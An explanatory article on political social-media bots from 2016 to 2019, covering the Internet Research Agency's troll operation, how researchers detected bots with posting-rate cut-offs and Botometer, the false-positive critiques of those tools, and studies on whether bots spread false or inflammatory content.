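# Automated disinformation bots and the proposals to ban or label them, 2016 to 2019

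## What was a political bot, and why did it become a public issue?

A political bot is a social media account that uses software to do all or most of its posting, sharing or liking of political material. Such accounts were active on Twitter (now X) by 2010, but they drew little notice outside computer science until 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Researchers reported heavy automated activity in the online arguments before both votes. Over the next three years, legislators drafted rules to label or ban bots, platforms deleted them in bulk, and scholars argued about how many there had been and whether they had changed anything.

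That argument combined two fears. One was about disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread deliberately to deceive or to make money (misinformation is the same thing without the intent). The other was that a few operators with enough accounts could make a fringe opinion look common, whether or not their posts were false.

### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

The word "bot" had several meanings, which complicated the debate. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) classified the programs and accounts called bots. Crawlers fetch and index web pages for search engines. They don't have accounts or talk to anyone, but they make up much of the traffic behind the claim, popular in articles about social media, that bots generate more than half of all web traffic. Chatbots hold conversations, and range from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated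 a psychoanalyst, to Apple's Siri and customer service assistants. "Spambot" first meant an infected computer that a criminal controlled remotely and used, along with thousands of others, to send junk mail. Later it also meant a program that fills comment sections with advertisements.

The political argument was about social bots, which are accounts on a platform that produce content automatically and interact with people, often while passing for human. A political bot is a social bot used for political purposes. Most social bots of the period were simple programs that posted scripted messages or copied other users' messages, and they could not keep up a conversation.

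People also run false identities by hand. Such an identity is called a sockpuppet, and a person who posts under false identities to provoke or mislead is called a troll. Some trolls are paid. Trolls are not bots, even if they run ten accounts and post all day, because they post manually.

A cyborg account is one that a person and a program run together. There is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes an account a cyborg. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether the term covers a user who schedules tweets in advance, or a broadcaster whose account posts automatically under occasional human supervision. During the 2017 British general election, some supporters let software campaign through their real profiles, so genuine accounts carried out automated activity. The detection tools that academics used worked poorly on such mixed accounts.

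Many bots were harmless. Weather bots posted forecasts, news organisations used bots to tweet each new article, and Wikipedia bots did routine maintenance. Activists in Latin America used bots to recruit volunteers against corruption. One Twitter bot, ImpostorBuster, was meant to combat antisemitism and hate speech. Twitter removed it, apparently because it broke a technical limit after hostile users had reported it.

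Gorwa and Guilbeault complained that policy discussions conflated all of these things. Journalists in the United States and Britain used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably, and some Polish speakers used both words for manipulation of any kind. Even one academic experiment on "bots" used accounts that the experimenter operated by hand. Gorwa and Guilbeault proposed asking how each account works, what it does and what its owner uses it for. Rules are hard to write because accounts that are alike in one of these respects can differ in another. The same software can run a weather account, an anti-corruption campaign or a foreign government's propaganda, so a rule about automation would cover all three, while a rule about purpose would require somebody to judge which politics are acceptable. A vague definition is also dangerous. Gorwa and Guilbeault point to Vietnam, whose government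 had pressed Facebook to remove "false accounts" that criticised it.

### How amplification worked

Operators used political bots mainly for amplification, which meant making a post look popular through automated shares, likes or replies so that people would notice it and ranking systems would promote it. They could register the accounts they needed in bulk under invented names or buy them ready-made from online sellers and marketing agencies.

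An operator with many accounts also needed a way to control them all at once. A platform's programming interface, or API, lets outside software use the service without opening the website, through commands such as posting text, sharing a post or following an account. Twitter kept its interface open and encouraged developers to build on it, so one program could hold the credentials of hundreds of accounts and send the same command through each of them within seconds. Gorwa and Guilbeault found that most of the Twitter bots on sale seemed to depend on this public interface, and inferred that tighter access would cut bot activity significantly. Twitter had reasons to hesitate, since automated accounts brought traffic and the company reported its number of monthly active users to shareholders. It did not announce a review process for developers who wanted access until January 2018, when it was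 under heavy public pressure. Facebook controlled its interface more closely after years of fighting spam, and had more trouble with sockpuppets than with bots.

Bots could gain much of their reach by posting at the same time. Twitter's list of trending topics favoured sudden rises in use over sheer volume, so if 500 accounts shared a post with a new hashtag (a searchable tag that groups posts on a topic) within ten minutes, they could count for more than many thousands of posts spread steadily over a busy topic. If the hashtag reached the list, people who followed none of the 500 accounts would see it. They would also see the share count, and could take it as a sign that others found the post worth passing on. Real users, and sometimes journalists, then carried the message further without the bots. Bots could also disrupt discussion. In Russia in 2011, when activists used Twitter to organise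 around an election, bots filled their hashtags with junk until the discussion was hard to follow.

The last step, sharing by people, is the best documented. Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman (2018), in *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation*, collected about 43 million tweets about the American election in the autumn of 2016 and searched them for accounts on a list of 2,752 Russian trolls that Congress had released. They found 221, of which 85 had written a total of 861 original tweets. The trolls rarely retweeted one another, but 40,224 users retweeted them a total of 83,719 times. The team estimated that only about 5 or 6 percent of the users were bots. Three accounts drew over 89 percent of the retweets, and one of those, TEN_GOP, which posed as the Republican Party of Tennessee, drew more than half.

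These figures are not evidence that bots pushed anything into a trending list, since trolls wrote the posts and most of the people who shared them were apparently ordinary users. Only the platforms could see how their ranking systems had treated a given burst of activity. Gorwa and Guilbeault judged it impossible for researchers to tell how far fake accounts had inflated likes and shares, above all on a closed platform such as Facebook. Platforms' own systems sometimes helped spread content without any bots. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose volume on social media appeared in October 2019, reported that Facebook officials had admitted that its recommendation engine in some cases suggested Russian operators' content to users who followed similar pages.

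### From a Massachusetts by-election to the Senate

One of the first known political uses of social bots came in January 2010, during a special election for a Senate seat in Massachusetts, when a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign against one of the candidates on Twitter. Later that year, before the midterm elections, bots posted thousands of tweets linking to websites that carried fake news. Researchers then reported bots disrupting political organising in Syria, Mexico and Russia. In many of these early cases nobody could establish who was behind the accounts, and the reports appeared mostly in specialist journals.

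Political bots gained a new audience with the Brexit referendum in June 2016 and the American election that November. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite studies suggesting that there "may have been" substantial bot activity on Twitter before both votes. The caution is warranted because the counts depended on detection methods that were open to dispute. In the United States, the subject soon became tied to a separate disclosure by Facebook, on 6 September 2017, that Russian buyers had paid for political and social advertisements on its platform. On 1 November the Senate Intelligence Committee questioned company representatives in public, and that autumn Twitter also had to testify before Congress about bots and foreign manipulation.

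On 16 February 2018 the Justice Department indicted thirteen Russians and three Russian companies in *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. By June of that year, legislators in California and the United States Senate had introduced bills requiring bots to disclose that they were bots. The bills gained their urgency from an operation that people had mostly carried out by hand.

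### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that registered in 2013 and employed hundreds of people. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with catering contracts from the Russian government, paid for it. By September 2016, the wider project it belonged to had a monthly budget of more than 1.25 million dollars, which also covered work aimed at Russians and at countries other than the United States. The section aimed at Americans, which staff at times called the "translator project", had more than eighty employees by July 2016.

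According to a Justice Department indictment, "specialists" at Russia's Internet Research Agency created accounts that appeared to belong to Americans and worked day and night shifts to match American time zones. Managers circulated lists of American holidays to help time posts, reviewed the posts for authenticity and tracked likes, comments and audience growth. Staff amplified posts by hand, using a main account to publish each post and auxiliary accounts to link to it and repost it. These are allegations that prosecutors chose to include, but former employees' interviews with journalists and a set of leaked internal documents largely agree with them. One former employee, Ludmila Savchuk, recalled a quota for each shift of five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. The leaked documents, from 2014, required each worker to run ten Twitter accounts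 and tweet fifty times a day.

In *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018), two researchers at Clemson University, examined what this labour produced. They took a list of 3,841 Twitter accounts that a House committee had linked to the Agency and gathered their tweets from June 2015 to the end of 2017. After excluding accounts that tweeted mainly in languages other than English, or not at all, they had about 1.9 million tweets. They read the accounts and sorted 1,133 of them into five types. When each researcher independently sorted the same fifty accounts, they agreed almost completely.

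| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | Nativist and populist messages, support for Trump, attacks on Democrats and moderate Republicans |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | Messages about race, gender and religion, many in the style of Black Lives Matter; attacks on Hillary Clinton |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | Links to genuine local news, under names such as OnlineMemphis |
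| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Entries in Twitter word games, some of them political |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | An invented story about contaminated turkeys at Thanksgiving 2015 |

Linvill and Warren describe all of these as troll accounts with human operators, but they state this as a premise and do not test it account by account. Some of the News Feed accounts may have been cyborgs, because the 54 accounts sent out links at a steady rate, about 600 tweets a day between them, which software can do well. The rest of the pattern suggests human operators. Within a working period, they tended to concentrate on one type of account and then move to another, and output jumped or stopped as managers shifted effort between types.

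The Agency may have used bots as well. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that its operatives "probably" used automated accounts to amplify selected messages, and outside analysts working for the committee found active bots that had likely come from a commercial network. Twitter separately identified 50,258 automated accounts that it believed had ties to Russia and that had tweeted about the election, but it could not definitively connect them to the Agency. It attributed about 3,800 accounts to the Agency. "Russian bots" did exist, but the accounts that became famous were run by staff, so a rule requiring automated accounts to identify themselves would not have covered them.

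A ban on false statements would have missed much of the output too. Only the Fearmonger accounts were devoted entirely to a fabricated story, and they produced about half of one percent of the tweets. Other accounts mixed falsehoods with other material. The Agency's Facebook page "Army of Jesus", which had more than 216,000 followers, posted devotional messages day after day. On 1 November 2016 it claimed that Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to devotional messages. The committee believed the Agency used harmless posts to build an audience and a persona, which it then exploited with an occasional post.

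Most of the political material was about issues Americans were already arguing over. *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (Badawy, Addawood and colleagues, 2018) found that trolls posing as conservatives wrote about refugees, terrorism and Islam, while those posing as liberals wrote about the police and school shootings. Race was the most common subject. More than 66 percent of the Agency's Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and about 96 percent of its YouTube videos dealt with race and police brutality. Only about 6 percent of its tweets and 7 percent of its Facebook posts named Trump or Clinton. The committee warned that these low shares did not mean the Agency was indifferent to the election, because the ordinary posts served to win trust. It found that the Agency had favoured Trump and worked against Clinton. A former employee described the task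 more broadly, as setting Americans "against their own government".

The Agency sometimes organised opposing rallies. In May 2016 its page "Heart of Texas" called a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another Agency page, "United Muslims of America", called a rally to defend Islamic knowledge at the same place and time. Neither page's advertisements mentioned the other event. Real people attended both, and the two crowds traded insults while local news crews filmed them. The advertisements for both events cost about 200 dollars. On 12 November, days after the election, the Agency organised two rallies in New York, one supporting the president-elect and one titled "Trump is NOT my President".

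## How did researchers identify bots, and how often were they wrong?

Researchers outside the platforms could see what an account posted but not whether a person or a program had posted it, so they had to infer automation from behaviour. The best-known figures came from two methods. The simpler one classed an account as automated if it posted more than a set number of times a day. The other used a classifier, a program trained on accounts already sorted into bots and humans, to score other accounts.

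### Fifty posts a day

A research project at Oxford on computational propaganda made the first method famous. For *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*, Howard and Kollanyi (2016) collected about 1.5 million tweets on the British referendum, posted by 313,832 accounts between 5 and 12 June 2016. They classed an account as using "heavy automation" if it posted at least 50 times a day, which they took to mean 350 tweets over the collection period. These accounts wrote 14 percent of the tweets analysed, while accounts that openly described themselves as bots wrote about 0.1 percent.

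First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing* gave journalists an economic rationale for the cut-off. An operator who wants volume can make a few accounts post a lot or many accounts post a little, and the second option costs much more. But the rule also sometimes flagged people who simply tweeted a lot.

Howard and Kollanyi wrote that very heavy human users might reach the tweeting rate used to identify bots, especially by retweeting, and that a dormant bot would fall below it. After looking closely at the ten busiest accounts, they judged seven of them almost certainly bots. A wider group of fewer than 2,000 accounts had each tweeted at least 100 times that week and together produced 32 percent of the traffic, but they wrote that not even the majority of these were bots. Yet their abstract listed this third of the traffic among its findings about political bots. Press reports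 left out these doubts. When the Oxford project turned to the American presidential debates, Motherboard reported that bots had generated a third of the pro-Trump tweets between the first and second debates and a fifth of the pro-Clinton ones.

The rule would also have missed the Internet Research Agency's News Feed accounts, possible cyborgs that averaged about eleven tweets a day each.

### How Botometer scored an account

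Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot, was the standard classifier. A user typed in a Twitter account name and got back a score. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, described the machinery. The program fetched up to 200 of the account's recent tweets and 100 tweets that mentioned it, and converted them into 1,150 numbers, called features, of six kinds:

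- the account's profile, such as its age, the length of its name and whether it kept the default picture
- the accounts that it retweeted or mentioned, or that retweeted or mentioned it
- the shape of the networks that those retweets and mentions formed
- timing, such as the gaps between consecutive tweets
- wording, such as the proportions of verbs and nouns
- sentiment, meaning the emotional tone of the words and emoticons

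A random forest of 100 decision trees then turned the features into a score. Each tree applied a series of tests to an account's features to classify it. The score was the share of trees that classified the account as a bot, so 70 trees gave 0.7. Later versions of the website showed the score on a scale from 0 to 5.

Varol and colleagues trained the decision-tree classifier on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 verified humans. The bots came from a "honeypot", a set of accounts that other researchers had created to post meaningless messages, on the assumption that only bots would follow them. On accounts of this kind, the classifier scored a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human 95 percent of the time (a measure called AUC, on which guessing earns 50 percent). The figure fell to 85 percent on more recent accounts that four volunteers had labelled by hand, and rose to 94 percent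 after retraining on both sets together. The volunteers' labels were also imperfect, since two volunteers looking at the same account agreed only 75 percent of the time.

Researchers who use bot scores must choose a threshold above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold produces more false positives (humans classed as bots), while a higher one misses more bots. Yang, Varol and colleagues surveyed 731 visitors to the Botometer website for *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019). Occasional users worried more about false positives, and frequent users worried more about missed bots. Many respondents wrongly took a score of 0.3 to mean that the account had a 30 percent chance of being a bot or was 30 percent automated.

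Published studies set the threshold for counting an account as a bot anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.76. After the developers recalibrated the tool's scores in May 2018, *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) used a threshold of 0.3 instead of the customary 0.5, on the ground that 0.3 on the new scale was as sensitive as 0.5 had been on the old one.

### The estimates for 2016 and 2017

The most cited figure for the American election came from Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*. They collected 20.7 million tweets by nearly 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October 2016, using 23 search terms tied to the candidates and debates. Twitter's limits on data requests kept them from scoring every account, so they ran BotOrNot on the 50,000 most active, which had written about 60 percent of the tweets. At a threshold of 0.5, it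 classed 7,183 of these accounts as bots, 40,163 as humans and the rest as undecided. Extrapolating to all users, they estimated that about 400,000 bots, nearly 15 percent of the users, had written 3.8 million tweets, nearly 19 percent of the total.

That extension is the weak step because it assumes that the busiest 2 percent of users contained the same share of bots as the other 98 percent, whom nobody scored. Frequent posting was also one of the signals that raised an account's bot score. Ferrara's later estimate for the same autumn, made with Badawy and Lerman, was only 5 or 6 percent.

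To estimate the share of bots on Twitter as a whole, Varol and colleagues scored about 14 million accounts that tweeted in English and had posted at least 90 times in three months from October 2015. They set the threshold for calling an account a bot at the score that classified the most accounts with known labels correctly. The estimated share was 9 percent with a model trained only on the old honeypot bots, and up to 15 percent with one trained only on the newer hand-labelled accounts. Twitter had estimated between 5 and 8.5 percent in a 2014 filing with the American securities regulator.

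Varol and colleagues estimated that 9 to 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots, but cautioned that the result depended heavily on how one defined a bot and on how sophisticated the bots were. Later commentators quoted the range as a measurement. Weighted to match the real mix of accounts, the first version of the classifier agreed with the human labels 86 percent of the time. If 9 to 15 percent of accounts were bots, a method that labeled every account human would have been right 85 to 91 percent of the time. The classifier still ranked accounts usefully, but its error rate was about as large as the share of bots it was supposed to measure.

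### Why a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 900 humans, or 90 people. Of the 170 accounts it flags, 53 percent belong to people. A researcher who counts the flags would report that 17 percent of the accounts are bots, when the actual share is 10 percent.

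Nothing in the detector has to change for these figures to get better or worse. The outcome depends on the base rate, the share of bots in the population to begin with:

| Bots per 1,000 accounts | Bots found | Humans flagged | People among flagged accounts | Bot share a simple count would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 93% | 10.7% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 53% | 17% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 11% | 45% |

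Developers usually test classifiers on roughly equal numbers of bots and humans, much as in the last row, but the first two rows are closer to the conditions in which people use the classifiers.

Botometer's developers understood the problem. In 2018 they added a second number, the "complete automation probability", which uses Bayes' theorem to take the base rate into account:

P(bot given score) = P(bot) × P(score given bot) / P(score)

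P(bot) is the expected share of accounts that are bots, before looking at any particular account. Yang and colleagues set it at 15 percent, citing the estimate by Varol and colleagues. This made the new number more conservative than the raw score, but the 15 percent estimate came from an earlier version of the same tool.

### The critics' tests

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that a person could easily classify, namely members of the American Congress and the German parliament, and bots that mostly announced themselves as bots. They also used a set of accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand. They scored more than 4,000 accounts every day for three months in 2019, then resampled the data so that bots made up 15 percent. At a threshold of 0.76, which a well-known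 German study had used, 41 percent of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and the tool missed about 80 percent of the bots. When the German politicians were the only humans in the sample, 76 percent of the flagged accounts belonged to people. Over the three months, 27 percent of the self-declared bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a study based on one day's scores might not reproduce on another day.

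Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected accounts that published studies had counted as bots, or would have counted. An earlier study had reported that 9.9 percent of the followers of seven German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8 percent. They then read through every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a bot score near the maximum. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

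The jump from 9.9 to 51.8 percent is probably partly due to the 2018 recalibration, which changed what a cut-off of 0.76 meant. This is still a problem with the tool, because readers of either figure would have had no way to know.

Gallwitz and Kreil drew their second sample from a study of vaccine tweets whose researchers, unusually, had shared their data. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts. Of the 121 flagged accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation, many of them belonging to doctors, nurses and researchers who used their own names. The other five were harmless, including a feed of Dutch research jobs. Some accounts were in the vaccine data only because they had shared a tweet about a sick golden retriever that needed a blood donor.

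Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, but their evidence is too limited to show that none existed. They checked only accounts that Botometer had flagged, so they could not tell which bots it had missed. Eleven accounts in the vaccine sample had disappeared before they could check them, and Twitter may have removed some of those for being bots. Twitter had found some 50,000 automated accounts with apparent ties to Russia. The two samples do show that a Botometer count with no manual check was nearly useless as an estimate of the number of malicious bots.

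They also argued that such counts are circular, because choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how many bots there are. This is true of raw counts, but a researcher who knows the detector's error rates can in principle correct them. If the detector catches 80 percent of bots and flags 10 percent of humans, and it flags 17 percent of a sample, the true share of bots is (17 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 10 percent. However, the error rates have to come from the population under study, and they varied widely. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer flagged 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018 and 0.4 percent in May 2019, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data. In 2019 it flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

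### What the developers changed

Botometer's developers conceded part of the criticism in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020). The paper showed that a classifier trained on one kind of bot did badly on others, because spam accounts, fake followers and political bots have different telltale features. Human accounts looked much the same across data sets. The fourth version of Botometer therefore trained a separate random forest for each of several classes of bot, alongside the general one, and used the result from the most confident forest. The team tested it partly on the accounts that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had used. Averaged over six test sets, the share of bots it caught rose from 42 to 84 percent, and the share of flagged accounts that were bots rose from 52 to 64 percent.

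The new version was a real improvement, mostly because it caught more bots. It made less progress in reducing how often humans were wrongly flagged, and the test sets had a much higher proportion of bots than Twitter did. On the largest combined set, which had slightly more bots than humans, the new version caught 86 percent of the bots, and 70 percent of the accounts it flagged were bots. These figures imply that it flagged about 39 percent of the humans. If the same rates held in a population with 15 percent bots, about 72 percent of the flagged accounts would be people.

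The developers also suggested that some of the German politicians might have used automation, in which case the tool would have been right about them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians it had misclassified and found one possible case, a member who had linked her Facebook page to her Twitter account. Most of the others had not tweeted recently.

Better algorithms could not make up for flawed training data. Fast Company Middle East reported that Zachary Schutzman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues trained a very simple model on a standard bot data set and reached about 99 percent accuracy, so high that they first suspected they had made a mistake. This suggests that the bots in the set differed from the humans in some superficial way that the model could exploit, and that high scores on such data are weak evidence of performance elsewhere. Gallwitz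 and Kreil noted that the researchers who collected the original honeypot accounts had called them "content polluters" and never claimed they were automated.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that a coordinated account reposting human-written material can look normal on its own, and that researchers may detect it only when they see other accounts posting in step with it. Some later methods therefore compare accounts to find coordination, but coordination doesn't prove automation, because people can also coordinate by hand.

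### Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68, the most quoted public source on "Russian bots", selected accounts through their networks rather than by posting rate or Botometer score. From August 2017 to December 2018, the website displayed the hashtags, topics and links most popular among some 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact sheet Hamilton 68 dashboard 2017 2018* explains that the site's owners started with networks that engaged with content from Russian state media and influence operations, then used an algorithm to pick the most influential accounts in them. They did not review every account individually, and they kept the list secret to protect the people on it from harassment.

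Journalists and politicians treated the site as a bot counter, although Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* reported in October 2018 that critics widely regarded it as educated guesswork. The dispute intensified in January 2023, when internal Twitter messages became public. Soave (2023), in *Twitter Files*, reported that Twitter employees had known the list was unreliable, and one message proposed calling it out publicly. The site's owners replied in a statement, printed in The Washington Times (2023), that their methodology had "never claimed this network represented 'Russian bots'". They pointed to an earlier clarification that some of the accounts were bots, some trolls and some real users, many of them outside Russia.

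The clarification was accurate, but the site had encouraged the misreading. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* pointed out that the original page had a section headed "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls". The site's owners said some of the people on the list were Americans who shared Russian material and might have no connection with Russia. Because the list was secret, nobody outside Twitter could easily check it.

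### After 2020

Some researchers have since acted on the criticism. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide from Botometer's developers, advises researchers to label a batch of accounts from their own topic by hand, and to repeat the analysis at several thresholds if they must divide accounts into two classes. The French study *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) hand-checked all 272 accounts in its sample that scored above 0.4 and removed none of them, citing the risk of false positives. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) ran its analysis at every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on the five-point scale, in steps of 0.1. Botometer could score only 66.9 percent of that study's 96,836 accounts. Most of the rest had been suspended or no longer existed, and bots are probably more common among suspended accounts than among those still online.

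Outside checks have become harder since 2023, when Twitter ended the free access to its data that Botometer and most academic studies of bots had relied on. A university team that wanted to repeat Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's tests, which used daily scores for thousands of accounts, would now have to pay for the data.

Language models, programs that write text on request, have changed what bots can post. Yang and colleagues predicted in 2019 that automated conversation and artificial profile pictures would make bots harder to tell from people, even for experts. Accounts that post a model's writing are a new kind of bot, and Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found that classifiers do worst on kinds missing from their training data. Features that measure wording should lose the most accuracy. Timing and network features depend less on what an account says, but an operator can easily vary posting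 times.

Errors of this size matter more in regulation than in research, where a false positive changes a percentage. Under a rule such as the 72-hour takedown requirement in an early version of California's bot bill, a person mistaken for a bot could lose their account.

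## Did bots spread falsehoods and make divisions worse?

Warnings about political bots usually claimed that bots took part in political discussion, that they spread false or angry material to more people than would otherwise have seen it, and that this changed what people believed or did. Each claim needs its own evidence, because bots can post without reaching many people, and a post can reach millions without changing anyone's mind. Political bots certainly existed, but the detectors of the time mistook so many people for bots that nobody could say how many there were. Several large studies measured how far bots spread material. Few studies measured effects on opinion or behaviour, and the two best designed of those were about trolls rather than bots.

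The wording of the research made it easy to confuse engagement with persuasion. *Red Bots Do It Better*, a study of the 2018 American midterm elections, classed 21.1 percent of nearly a million accounts as bots and attributed 30.6 percent of the tweets to them. It concluded that conservative bots were more "effective" than liberal ones at influencing people. All four of its measures of effectiveness were based on replies and retweets, such as the proportion of bots' tweets that at least one person retweeted, but people who retweet a bot may already have agreed with it.

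### Did bots carry false stories further?

The strongest evidence that bots helped false stories spread came from Indiana University. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, tracked 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they collected 389,569 articles from these sites and every public tweet that linked to one, about 13.6 million tweets. They ran Botometer, the university's bot-detection tool, on a random sample of the accounts that had shared the articles. It classed 6 percent of them as bots, but those accounts had posted 31 percent of the tweets. Among the 961 most active sharers, it classed 33 percent as bots.

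The team also found that bots were especially common among the accounts that shared an article within seconds of its first appearance on Twitter, when a few shares could make it look popular. Likely bots also tended to mention or reply to users with many followers, presumably in the hope that these users would pass the link on. One account tagged Donald Trump 19 times while posting a single false story that illegal immigrants had cast millions of votes. People retweeted these articles from bots as often as from other people.

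*Bots, elections, and social media* (Ferrara, 2019) reported the same pattern for the 2016 election. People retweeted bots and humans at about the same rate but replied to humans much more. Ferrara took this to mean that bots were very good at getting people to pass on their messages. Detector error could also explain the similar retweet rates. If many of the accounts classed as bots were really people, others would retweet them at the same rate.

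It is also unclear whether the articles would have spread less without bots. An account that posts a link within seconds may be the website's own automated feed, and a story that appeals to people will also attract bots. Ferrara found that bursts of bot activity often came slightly before bursts of human activity during MacronLeaks, a campaign to smear Emmanuel Macron just before the French presidential election of May 2017. The bots may have set off the human sharing, or they may have reacted faster to the same leak.

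Shao and colleagues simulated how removing accounts would have affected the spread of low-credibility articles. They rebuilt the pre-election retweet network of 630,368 accounts and deleted accounts one at a time. Deleting those with the highest bot scores removed most of these articles. Deleting the most influential accounts worked even better, but those were unlikely to be bots. The simulation assumes that people who lost one source of a link would not have found it through another, so it probably overstates the effect of removing accounts.

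A few months after the Indiana team first released its results, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, seemed to contradict them. They collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 that spread claims six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. A cascade is a tweet making a claim and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows. False claims were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. This gap stayed the same when the team removed accounts that a detector classed as bots, because bots sped up true and false claims about equally. The result also held with a second detector, at other thresholds, and after the team deleted every cascade that a bot had started. They concluded that false news spreads further because people are more likely to pass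 it on.

The two studies differ in what they count as false. Vosoughi and colleagues used individual claims that fact-checkers had ruled on, while Shao and colleagues counted every article from 120 websites, though fact-checkers had not examined most of the articles. When Shao and colleagues checked a random sample, they could verify fewer than 15 percent.

The two studies also measured different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people alone would retweet a false story 170 times and a true one 100 times, and that bots add 50 percent to each. The totals become 255 and 150. The false story still gets 70 percent more retweets than the true one, so bots do not explain its lead, which is what Vosoughi and colleagues found. But bots account for a third of the false story's retweets, close to the share Shao and colleagues found. Bots could therefore have spread a lot of false material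 without favouring it over true material.

Press coverage missed this distinction. MIT News, the university's own outlet, wrote that the spread of false information was "essentially not due to bots", but the study had tested only whether bots explained the difference in how false and true news spread. In their one comparison, Shao and colleagues found that bots did not amplify articles from fact-checking sites in the same way. Fact-checks are unusual articles, though, so this doesn't show how bots treated ordinary accurate news.

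Shao and colleagues also attributed the disagreement to Vosoughi and colleagues overlooking bots that reshare links first posted by people. This is partly fair. Vosoughi and colleagues removed bots of every kind, but deleting a bot's retweet from the record does not necessarily delete the human retweets it prompted. Both teams used the Indiana detector, so its errors affect both results.

### A few very busy people

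Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to public voter registration records, which removed most bots. They followed 16,442 accounts from August to early December 2016 and counted links to about 300 sites that published fabricated or badly edited news. One-tenth of one percent of the accounts, or about 16 people, posted 79.8 percent of these links. One percent of the accounts received 80 percent of the exposures to these links in their feeds.

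The median heavy sharer tweeted 71 times a day, while the median account in the whole panel tweeted once every ten days. Grinberg and colleagues thought many of the heavy sharers were cyborg accounts, because they posted personal comments and photographs alongside a stream of political retweets, and some of the tweets appeared to come from apps. A detector that sorts accounts into humans and bots can't classify such accounts well, and the Indiana study may have put some of them in its 6 percent and others in its 94 percent.

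Panel members other than the heaviest users saw few links to these sites. Their feeds contained about 204 on average during the last month of the campaign, and they would have seen around ten of those if people see about 5 percent of their feed. These sites supplied about 1.2 percent of the political links in the average feed.

Grinberg and colleagues found that people who saw a link matching their politics were about as likely to share it from a fake source as from a genuine one. They suggested that fake news may not be more viral than real news, which conflicts with Vosoughi and colleagues' finding. Grinberg's team classified publishers, while Vosoughi's classified individual claims, and unreliable sites publish some stories that are dull or true. Both teams held people mostly responsible. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, limiting each account to 20 political links a day cut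 content from fake news sources by 32 percent and affected only 1 percent of the content posted by accounts other than the heaviest sharers. Such a limit would not require anyone to decide which accounts are bots.

Even modest reach could matter if it was concentrated in swing states. In *Social Media, News and Political Information during the US Election*, Howard, Kollanyi and colleagues (2017) sorted about 7 million election tweets from the first eleven days of November 2016 by state. They compared each state's share of links to junk news, Russian outlets and WikiLeaks with its share of political tweeting. Swing states had about 5 percent more such links than their political tweeting would predict. Wisconsin, which Trump won by less than a point, had about 15 percent fewer. The researchers counted links from all accounts, so their results do not show that bots in particular were responsible.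 Shao and colleagues looked for signs that bots had targeted swing states and found none.

### Did bots inflame arguments?

Much of the material that worried legislators was angry but not false. *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018), the best-known study of bots and anger, uses about 3.6 million tweets from around the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017, when police used force against voters. A classifier built for the study, which looked only at account details such as those on a profile, labelled nearly one in three users a bot and attributed 23.6 percent of the posts to them. In testing, it wrongly flagged about 12 percent of humans, and correcting for that would bring bots' share of users closer to a quarter.

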